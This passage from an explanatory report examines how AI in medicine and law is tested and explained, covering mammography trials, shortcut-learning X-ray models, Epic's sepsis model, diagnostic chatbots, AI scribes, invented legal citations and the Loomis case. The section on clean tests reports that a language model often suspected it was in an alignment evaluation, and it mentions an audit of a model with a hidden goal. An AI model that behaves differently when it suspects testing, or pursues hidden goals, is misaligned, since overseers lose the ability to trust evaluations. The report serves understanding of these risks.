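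To calculate these percentages, the researchers also had to count the cancers that screening missed. Doctors diagnose these "interval cancers" between two screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is about 82 of 53,043 women and 93 of 52,872, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

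The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI-supported screening, but chance could explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, so it passed narrowly. They can conclude that AI doesn't lead to many more interval cancers, but not that it leads to fewer.

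The rise in detection is also hard to interpret. Based on the published rates, radiologists found roughly 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without. Despite the difference of about 80, only 11 fewer women had a cancer diagnosed afterwards. Some of the extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have found, when they were harder to treat. Others may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many cancers were of each kind.

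Testing AI on even this one narrow task required a very large trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when using AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The Swedish results apply to the whole arrangement, including the radiologists, and not to the AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares an AI system with the first human reader at five screening services. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the human reader 7.54, but the AI would have called back 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%, which means ten more recalls per 1,000 women for about two more cancers found. A clinic that replaced a radiologist with AI therefore couldn't assume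 it would match the Swedish results. Still, both studies measured the benefits and drawbacks of using AI without needing to explain how it recognises a tumour.

### Faults that good scores concealed

The model that rated asthma patients as less likely to die of pneumonia had passed its tests. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate, a neural network, scored 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted measurements, scored 0.77.

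Rich Caruana had worked on the network, and in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) he and his colleagues explain why the team decided not to use it on patients. Another researcher had trained a readable set of rules on the same data, and one rule was that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma died less often only because they received intensive care. The team concluded that the network had probably learned the same pattern, so they chose logistic regression even though it scored lower.

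Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have helped, because its predictions about them would have been correct too. A trial in which the network decided who went home would have exposed the fault, but perhaps only after asthma patients had died.

The readable model exposed a misleading pattern in the data, which any other model trained on the same data could also have learned. Nobody had to look inside the network to find it. A hospital can use the same check today, even if it then installs a black box.

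Some X-ray models have the related fault of relying on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two places but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, and a network could identify where an image came from almost perfectly. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave a score of 0.86. The network could therefore have achieved much of its score without recognising pneumonia.

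In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave and colleagues found a larger drop in their networks' scores, from 0.995 on images from the original sources to about 0.70 on images from elsewhere. Heat maps and altered images showed that the networks relied partly on printed markers and on how patients were positioned. Testing at new hospitals alone showed that something was wrong. But without the heat maps and altered images, the developers might have blamed the new hospitals' equipment or patients, and trained the next version on data with the same flaw.

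A third case was a model that many hospitals had already installed. Epic, which makes software for managing patients' records, sold it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, in a study published in 2021. At the alert level they examined, it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and about seven in eight alerts were false.

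Epic's sepsis model was a form of logistic regression rather than a neural network, so it was a black box mainly because the company kept the formula secret. One of its inputs was whether doctors had ordered antibiotics, which they often do when they already suspect an infection. Doctors who could read the formula might have asked whether the model's scores predicted sepsis or reflected their own suspicions.

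Epic has since changed the model. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that a new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024, another Michigan team reported that the original version did no better than chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis. Neither Michigan result applies to the new version, which needs its own tests.

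An independent test eventually revealed the sepsis model's poor performance, but hospitals had already been using the model for years. The company's own figures had given them little reason to check it.

### High scores and real patients

Language models now do very well on medical questions, but few researchers have tested them on clinical work. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 cites a review of more than 500 clinical studies, only 5% of which used real clinical data. Even testing a model on real records does not measure whether patients get better.

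The most impressive recent result comes from simulated cases. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system first selects questions about the patient's history and physical examination. It then chooses tests, uses the results to revise its possible diagnoses, and orders more tests if necessary. Most earlier systems received all the information at once.

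EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system was right on 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors were right on 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

The size of the advantage depends on how the doctors worked. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, reported that it was four times as accurate as experienced physicians working without references. When doctors can use references, as they can in practice, the ratio falls to 2.3. Microsoft also compared the system with individual doctors, although a hospital would usually bring in specialists for such difficult cases.

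A written case also differs from a patient, who may forget a symptom, describe it badly or ignore the advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by giving 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asking them what might be wrong and whether to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search.

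The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. They did so in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, partly because people left out important details. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their own final answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

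Tests without human participants did not predict these problems. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on related exam questions while participants using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results were only weakly related to the humans' results.

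The participants weren't ill, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Still, the study supports London's side of the argument in one respect. Even with a complete explanation of the models' internals, the researchers would have had to test the models with people to learn what users would leave out and which suggestions they would ignore.

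*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 real patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use a records system with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a doctor to consult.

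Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial didn't show that the model improved patients' health, although a small benefit is possible.

The model improved the notes. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high if the clinician had AI. They also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had issued its most serious warning, and rated 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only 20% of these cases, and the experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.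 Better notes didn't lead to a clear improvement in health, perhaps partly because clinicians often didn't follow good advice.

Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors'. The study should show whether the system stays accurate with real patients. To learn whether patients recover faster or live longer, researchers would need a trial that follows them after diagnosis.

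### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of cases, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that *n* tests produce no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest failure rate that *n* clean tests leave open is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

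| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not excluded | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The table's first row matches a real study. Google's chatbot AMIE took medical histories from 98 patients at a clinic and suggested possible diagnoses while doctors watched. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, and describes the chatbot as "conversationally safe" under this supervision. But a true rate of about one stop in every 33 conversations could still produce this result. The doctors also corrected or added to as many as six conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Without supervision,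 some of those patients might have gone home with wrong or incomplete information.

A rate of 1,000 failures per million may be acceptable if each failure is a clumsy sentence in a letter, but not if each is a fatal dose. The calculation gives an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but tests without failures can't establish that alone.

A single failure in *n* tests raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. If a developer corrects the fault, the new version needs its own tests, and the developer can't simply delete the failure from the old results.

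The limit for a particular group can also be much weaker than the overall limit. If 1% of the patients in 3,000 error-free tests have severe kidney disease, only 30 tests involve such patients. The limit for them is about 10%, compared with about 0.1% for all patients.

Test cases are also hard to make independent of one another. Testers learn much less from rewording one question a hundred times than from asking a hundred different questions. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers attributed no serious harm to the AI among the 4,693 patients in the main analysis. The formula gives a limit of about 640 per million, but the true limit is higher because many patients saw the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and estimate that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes such as death or hospitalisation could take more than 100,000 patients.

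The calculation also assumes that use will resemble the tests, an assumption that would have been false for the pneumonia network. Some language models also recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, even a million passed tests may be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

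Understanding can sometimes rule out a failure that testing can't. For example, UpDoc's readable rule for insulin doses includes a maximum. A programmer who checks that the rule enforces this maximum knows it will never recommend a higher dose, whatever the patient enters. Testers would need three million results without such an overdose to be confident that the rate is at most one per million. Nobody can currently read a large network well enough to give a similar guarantee, but developers can add a simple limit on its output.

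### Whether explanations improve decisions

People who want models to explain their answers usually assume that explanations help users notice when a model is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without a model's help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

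The researchers then showed the clinicians advice from AI models, including some they had deliberately biased. One biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays. With the biased models, these maps highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have warned the clinicians.

| Type of model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
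|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased advice, and even that could have been chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI models could be biased in this way, so many may not have been looking for signs of it.

Later experiments found similar results. Tirtha Chanda and colleagues (2024) asked 116 dermatologists to diagnose possible skin cancers. AI advice raised their accuracy from about 66% to 72%. When the system also pointed out the visual signs that dermatologists use, accuracy was about 73%, which wasn't a significant improvement. The explanations did increase the doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system.

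In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice on chest X-rays to 220 physicians. One marked the relevant part of the image, and the other showed similar images from past cases. When the AI was right, physicians who saw the marked image were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw past cases. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Marking the image may have made good advice more persuasive, but neither type of explanation protected most physicians from bad advice.

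These experiments mostly showed clinicians an explanation of a single answer while they decided about one patient. Explanations worked much better for Caruana's and DeGrave's teams, who examined whole models, had time to look for patterns across many patients and were free to reject a model. In Anthropic's blind audit of a language model with a hidden goal, the successful teams also investigated the model as a whole. This evidence favours Ghassemi's proposal to give explanations to auditors, but it gives hospitals little reason to expect that a heat map beside each diagnosis will help doctors catch more of the AI's mistakes.

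A hospital that wants explanations alongside an AI's advice can still test them, as it would any other feature. It could give some doctors the advice with explanations and others the advice alone, and include cases where the AI is known to be wrong. If the doctors who see explanations reject no more of the wrong advice than the others do, the hospital should not count the explanations as a safeguard.

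### Choosing the evidence for each fault

No single method catches all the faults described above:

| Fault | Tests on stored cases | Trials with real users or patients | Examining the model or its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| An X-ray shortcut | Find it if the cases come from new hospitals | Can find it | Can identify the cause |
| Past treatment that makes patients look safer than they are | Miss it if the patients had the same treatment | Can find it, but may harm patients first | Found it before use |
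| Users who leave out symptoms or ignore advice | Miss it | Can find it | Doesn't help |
| A very rare failure | Need too many cases | Need too many patients | Can rule it out for a simple rule, but not yet for a large network |

Testing can replace explanation when a model does one fixed task, the right answer soon becomes known, and the patients and users resemble those in the test. Mammography comes close to meeting these conditions. A Swedish clinic that follows the tested procedure, keeps counting interval cancers and retests after updates would gain little by waiting to use the AI until someone could explain how it works.

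Explanation is more useful when the records used to score a model contain the same error as the model, or when the actual outcomes come too late to test it before people rely on it. A model that predicts who will have a stroke in the next ten years takes ten years to check fully, and by then doctors will have based many treatments on its predictions. Rudin's argument for demanding a readable alternative is strongest for models like this, which use tables of measurements. Even where the black box is more accurate, a readable model trained on the same data gives doctors a chance to notice a pattern like the one for asthma.

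General chatbots are the hardest case, because neither testing nor explanation covers most of what they do. Testing one use at a time, as the Kenyan trial did, is the best option for now, but it leaves rare and severe failures largely unmeasured. A hospital that uses a chatbot where such a failure could kill a patient therefore needs a separate safeguard, such as a fixed limit on doses or a pharmacist who checks each prescription before seeing the chatbot's advice.

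## What has gone wrong in medicine and law

A doctor using AI may miss a growth, and a lawyer using it may cite a case that doesn't exist. The patient or client usually has no say in whether the professional uses AI. Whether a better understanding of the model would have protected them depends on what went wrong.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors who had got used to this help performed without it.

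A study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they began using AI in late 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

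A drop of this size could matter to patients. In 2014, Douglas Corley and colleagues found that for each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate, patients had a 3% lower risk of later bowel cancer. If the higher detection rate causes the lower risk, a six-point drop would raise the risk by about 20% (1 ÷ 0.97⁶ ≈ 1.20).

The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warns against blaming AI alone. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a smaller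 share than they had found without it in the first. AI usually raises detection, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too.

Marcin Romańczyk, who helped lead the study, suspects that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI (Fortune, 2025). A doctor who expects the software to mark every growth may search less carefully. If that is what happened, a complete explanation of the software's network would not have prevented the decline. Clinics could instead have doctors regularly work without AI and track how many growths they find.

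### Notes that AI writes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note for the medical record. Doctors in several hospital systems reported spending up to 83% less time on notes, according to Stanford HAI. But a false sentence in a note can stay in the record for years and mislead doctors who weren't at the visit.

In 2025, Elham Asgari and colleagues, some of whom work for Tortus, a company that sells software for writing medical notes, measured the errors in notes written by a language model. Doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes that the model had written from transcripts of consultations. They found that the model had invented 191 of the sentences, or 1.47%, and judged that 44% of these could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. That is about one serious invention for every five notes. These figures include early versions of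 the system. The team reduced serious errors below published rates for human note-takers by changing the model's instructions and the steps it followed, without studying the network's internals.

Errors can also arise earlier, when software turns speech into text. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that about 1% of transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. These additions were more common for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder, who tend to pause for longer. The Associated Press reported that year that a medical tool that the company Nabla built on Whisper deleted the original recordings, so a doctor who doubted a sentence couldn't check it against the audio.

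Neither study traced an injury to a false note. Better knowledge of Whisper's internals might explain why it fills silences with words. Even without that knowledge, the errors would be easier to catch if companies had to keep each recording until the doctor had approved the note.

### Denied insurance claims

In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care that patients' doctors considered necessary, and that the program was wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says it uses the program to plan care, not to decide coverage.

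The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint also alleges that about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to appeal, so we can't infer from these reversals how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, including one for breach of contract, partly because UnitedHealth's documents had promised that doctors and clinical staff would make coverage decisions. The judge ruled only on whether the alleged conduct would breach the contract, not on whether it had occurred. A US Senate subcommittee found from company records that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, but it did not establish that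 the program caused the rise.

The insurer Cigna used a much simpler program, ProPublica reported in 2023. It checked whether a patient's diagnosis was on a list of accepted reasons for a test or treatment. If it wasn't, a company doctor could reject the claim without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine claims.

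Even if nH Predict's estimates are right on average, they do harm if an insurer treats them as limits, because some patients need more time than average. American rules already require private insurers in Medicare to consider each patient's circumstances. Publishing the formula would make it easier for patients to challenge the estimates, but if the allegations are true, enforcing that requirement would have protected them better.

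### A case that didn't exist

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find helpful cases and cited them in a document, but at least six of them didn't exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document without reading any of the cases.

Schwartz had looked for the full text of one case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it, according to *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 ruling by the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. He assumed that ChatGPT had access to something he didn't. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. When Avianca's lawyers and the judge couldn't find the cases either, the two lawyers submitted extracts that ChatGPT had also invented. Judge Kevin Castel called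 the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". He fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

Some of the false citations were partly correct. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court decision in volume 516 of one series of law reports, but ChatGPT placed it in volume 516 of a different series and credited it to a different court. It also gave a real bankruptcy case the right volume number, 330, but the wrong series. The model seems to have learned what citations look like and parts of some real ones, and filled in the rest with plausible details.

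Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, identify two causes of such inventions. One arises when a model learns from text. Spelling follows patterns, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. A model that has seen too little evidence can't tell the true date from the 364 others. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

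The error rate when judging statements is how often the model's own probabilities would misclassify them, when half are true and half are random falsehoods. δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, and is usually small at this stage. If δ is small and false statements vastly outnumber valid ones, a model that misjudges 10% of statements will write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time. In a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

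This doesn't mean that models have to invent citations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, finds no statistical need for models to make up article titles, because few titles appear only once. The same is probably true of well-known court decisions, which judges cite repeatedly.

The other cause is the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and "I don't know" would score higher. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests along these lines.

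The analysis by Kalai and colleagues doesn't depend on how the network is built, so researchers can explain why models invent things without tracing any one model's computation. Studying a model's activations may still help detect when it has invented something, and Kalai and colleagues cite research suggesting that activations contain signs of whether an answer is correct. But a lawyer can already look up whether a case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so.

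### From one case to 2,334

By late November 2026, the French researcher Damien Charlotin had found 2,334 court decisions involving AI hallucinations, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His database lists 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline and doesn't consider the problem a major one.

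The latest figures will probably rise, because some decisions are added to the database late. It grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, more than it lists so far for the fourth quarter, so some of the new entries must be decisions from earlier quarters. A later check could still show a decline, but perhaps a smaller one.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The count can't provide an error rate because it leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, and because nobody knows how many documents lawyers have written with AI. Other tallies use broader definitions. For example, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

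Many of the people involved aren't lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 for lawyers in October. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that chatbots were the tools most often used. But Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117 of the lawyers' entries.

Judges have also issued orders containing false material from AI. In 2025, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew or replaced such orders. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) reports that an intern in Neals's court had used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting order contained quotations that didn't exist. The two judges' orders also misquoted state law and named people who weren't part of the case, according to the Senate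 Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

Errors in a judge's order are more worrying than errors in a lawyer's filing because the order takes effect unless someone challenges it. Both judges responded with more checking. Wingate now requires a second review of every draft and a printed copy of each case it cites. Neals has also banned staff from drafting opinions with AI. The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) has advised federal judges and staff to verify everything AI produces and not to delegate decisions to it.

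### Tools built for lawyers

Legal publishers sell AI that first searches a database of real cases and then writes an answer from what it finds. This should make invented cases rarer, but the model can still misread a real one. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such tools in 2024 with more than 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it:

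| Tool | Share of answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 43% |

One question was why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise and added another error. A program that only checks whether a case exists would not catch this kind of mistake.

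LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with these results because they seem to come from older versions of the products. The company Vals AI published a newer test in October 2025, in which three legal research tools and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% on about 200 questions and lawyers scored 69%. The largest legal publishers didn't take part, so the test doesn't show how much Lexis or Westlaw has improved.

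Errors still reach courts. In an April 2026 case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Regular independent tests would help law firms choose a tool, and lawyers could catch most of the remaining errors by reading the cited decisions.

### The secret score in *State v. Loomis*

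In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the state's judges to consider COMPAS scores. The problem was secrecy about how the scores were calculated. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its scales, which covered pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending.

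The report containing the scores warned against using them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The prosecutor relied on them anyway. The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this kept him from checking the accuracy of the information used to sentence him. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, such as the number of times police had arrested him, and argue that the scores were wrong. But he couldn't find out how much each answer counted. Without the formula, the two sides couldn't settle how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis contended that it treated being a man as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared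 him with other men.

The court upheld the sentence but set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must warn that:

- the formula is secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
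- some studies suggest that the tool may overstate the risk for minority offenders;
- nobody had checked its accuracy on people in Wisconsin;
- its developers designed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

The warnings give judges reasons to doubt a score but no guidance on how much to discount it. The court also accepted the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. Nobody can test that claim, because the judge had already seen the scores.

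Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS" was a significant problem. The lawyers could answer few of the justices' questions about how it worked, and the court had rejected Northpointe's request to submit a brief. Abrahamson also cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests performed as well as COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, in 2017.

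A court or legislature could have ended this secrecy by ordering Northpointe to publish the formula, but publishing a large neural network would not have explained its scores.

### Automation bias

Schwartz trusted ChatGPT even after failing to find *Varghese*. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it conflicts with one's own judgement or other evidence. People can also make the opposite error and miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as may have happened in the Polish clinics.

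In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured radiologists' bias toward accepting AI suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and made some deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time with right suggestions and 46% with wrong ones.

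Explaining a model's internals could not have helped these radiologists, because there was no model. Experience helped, but not enough to make human checking reliable. A hospital could ask doctors to record their own opinion before they see the AI's, which would at least show how often the AI changes their minds.

### Who is liable

If an AI program and a radiologist both miss a tumour on a scan, the patient could sue the radiologist for negligence. The patient would have to show that a reasonable doctor would have acted differently, so a radiologist who followed a well-tested program might escape liability. The patient could also sue the program's maker for selling a defective product. In many American states, this means showing that a safer design was possible, which is hard if nobody can say what in the network caused the error.

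Test results might fill this gap. If an earlier version of the program, or a competitor's, finds tumours like this one much more reliably, the patient can argue, without explaining the mechanism, that the maker should have done better. But the maker usually holds the most useful test results.

European law shifts more of the burden to the maker. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. If technical complexity makes it excessively hard for a patient to prove a defect, but the patient shows that one is likely, the court must presume the defect exists. The maker then has to rebut this, so if nobody can explain the error, the maker is more likely to pay. The directive applies only to products sold after that date. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on negligence claims.

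Legal filings raise fewer of these difficulties. Under American court rules, lawyers are responsible for what they sign, whichever tool they used. Castel could see that *Varghese* didn't exist and didn't need to know why ChatGPT had invented it.

### Counting incidents

Stanford HAI's AI Index counts 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. But AI use also grew. If use had doubled, incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%.

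The total also depends on what people notice and report. Charlotin's database contains about 940 decisions from before 2026, mostly from 2025, which is far more than all the incidents in the AI Index for 2025. The index therefore can't have counted each decision separately. The US court administration doesn't systematically track such cases. An incident can be anything from one false citation to a faulty program that affects thousands of patients, so the totals are a poor measure of harm.

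### The failures by cause

| Failure | Main cause | What would probably have helped most | Role of unexplained internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer adenomas found without AI | Perhaps reliance on AI; perhaps workload or different patients | Practice without AI and tracking of results | None |
| False sentences in medical notes | The model invented text and nobody caught it | Testing, and keeping the recordings | Partial |
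| Coverage denials (alleged) | The insurer treated estimates as limits | Proper review of each patient | Little; the formula is secret |
| Invented cases in legal filings | Nobody looked them up, or people ignored the result | Checking citations | Partial |
| Judges' faulty orders | Staff used AI and nobody checked the drafts | A second review | Partial |
| Errors by legal research tools | The model misread or misused its sources | Independent tests and reading the sources | Partial |
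| Loomis's risk scores | The company kept the formula secret and the judge used the scores despite a warning | Disclosure and limits on use | None |

None of these seven failures was caused mainly by system internals that nobody can explain. In four of them, a language model produced a false statement, and nobody can fully trace why. Better interpretability tools might eventually flag such statements automatically, but people could have caught most of them by checking a recording or looking up a case.

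These failures became known partly because they were easy to check. But researchers could identify the X-ray networks' reliance on printed markers only by examining how the models reached their answers. A patient whose disease such a network misses may never learn that a marker was the reason, so lists of known failures probably underrepresent the cases where understanding the model would have mattered most.

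## Effects on scientific knowledge and on learning

A patient with pneumonia needs the right treatment, whether or not anyone can explain how an AI system reached the diagnosis. In science and education, understanding is also a goal. A model may predict the result of an experiment without helping scientists understand why it happened, and a student who copies a correct answer from a chatbot may be unable to solve the next problem alone.

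### Predicting a protein's shape

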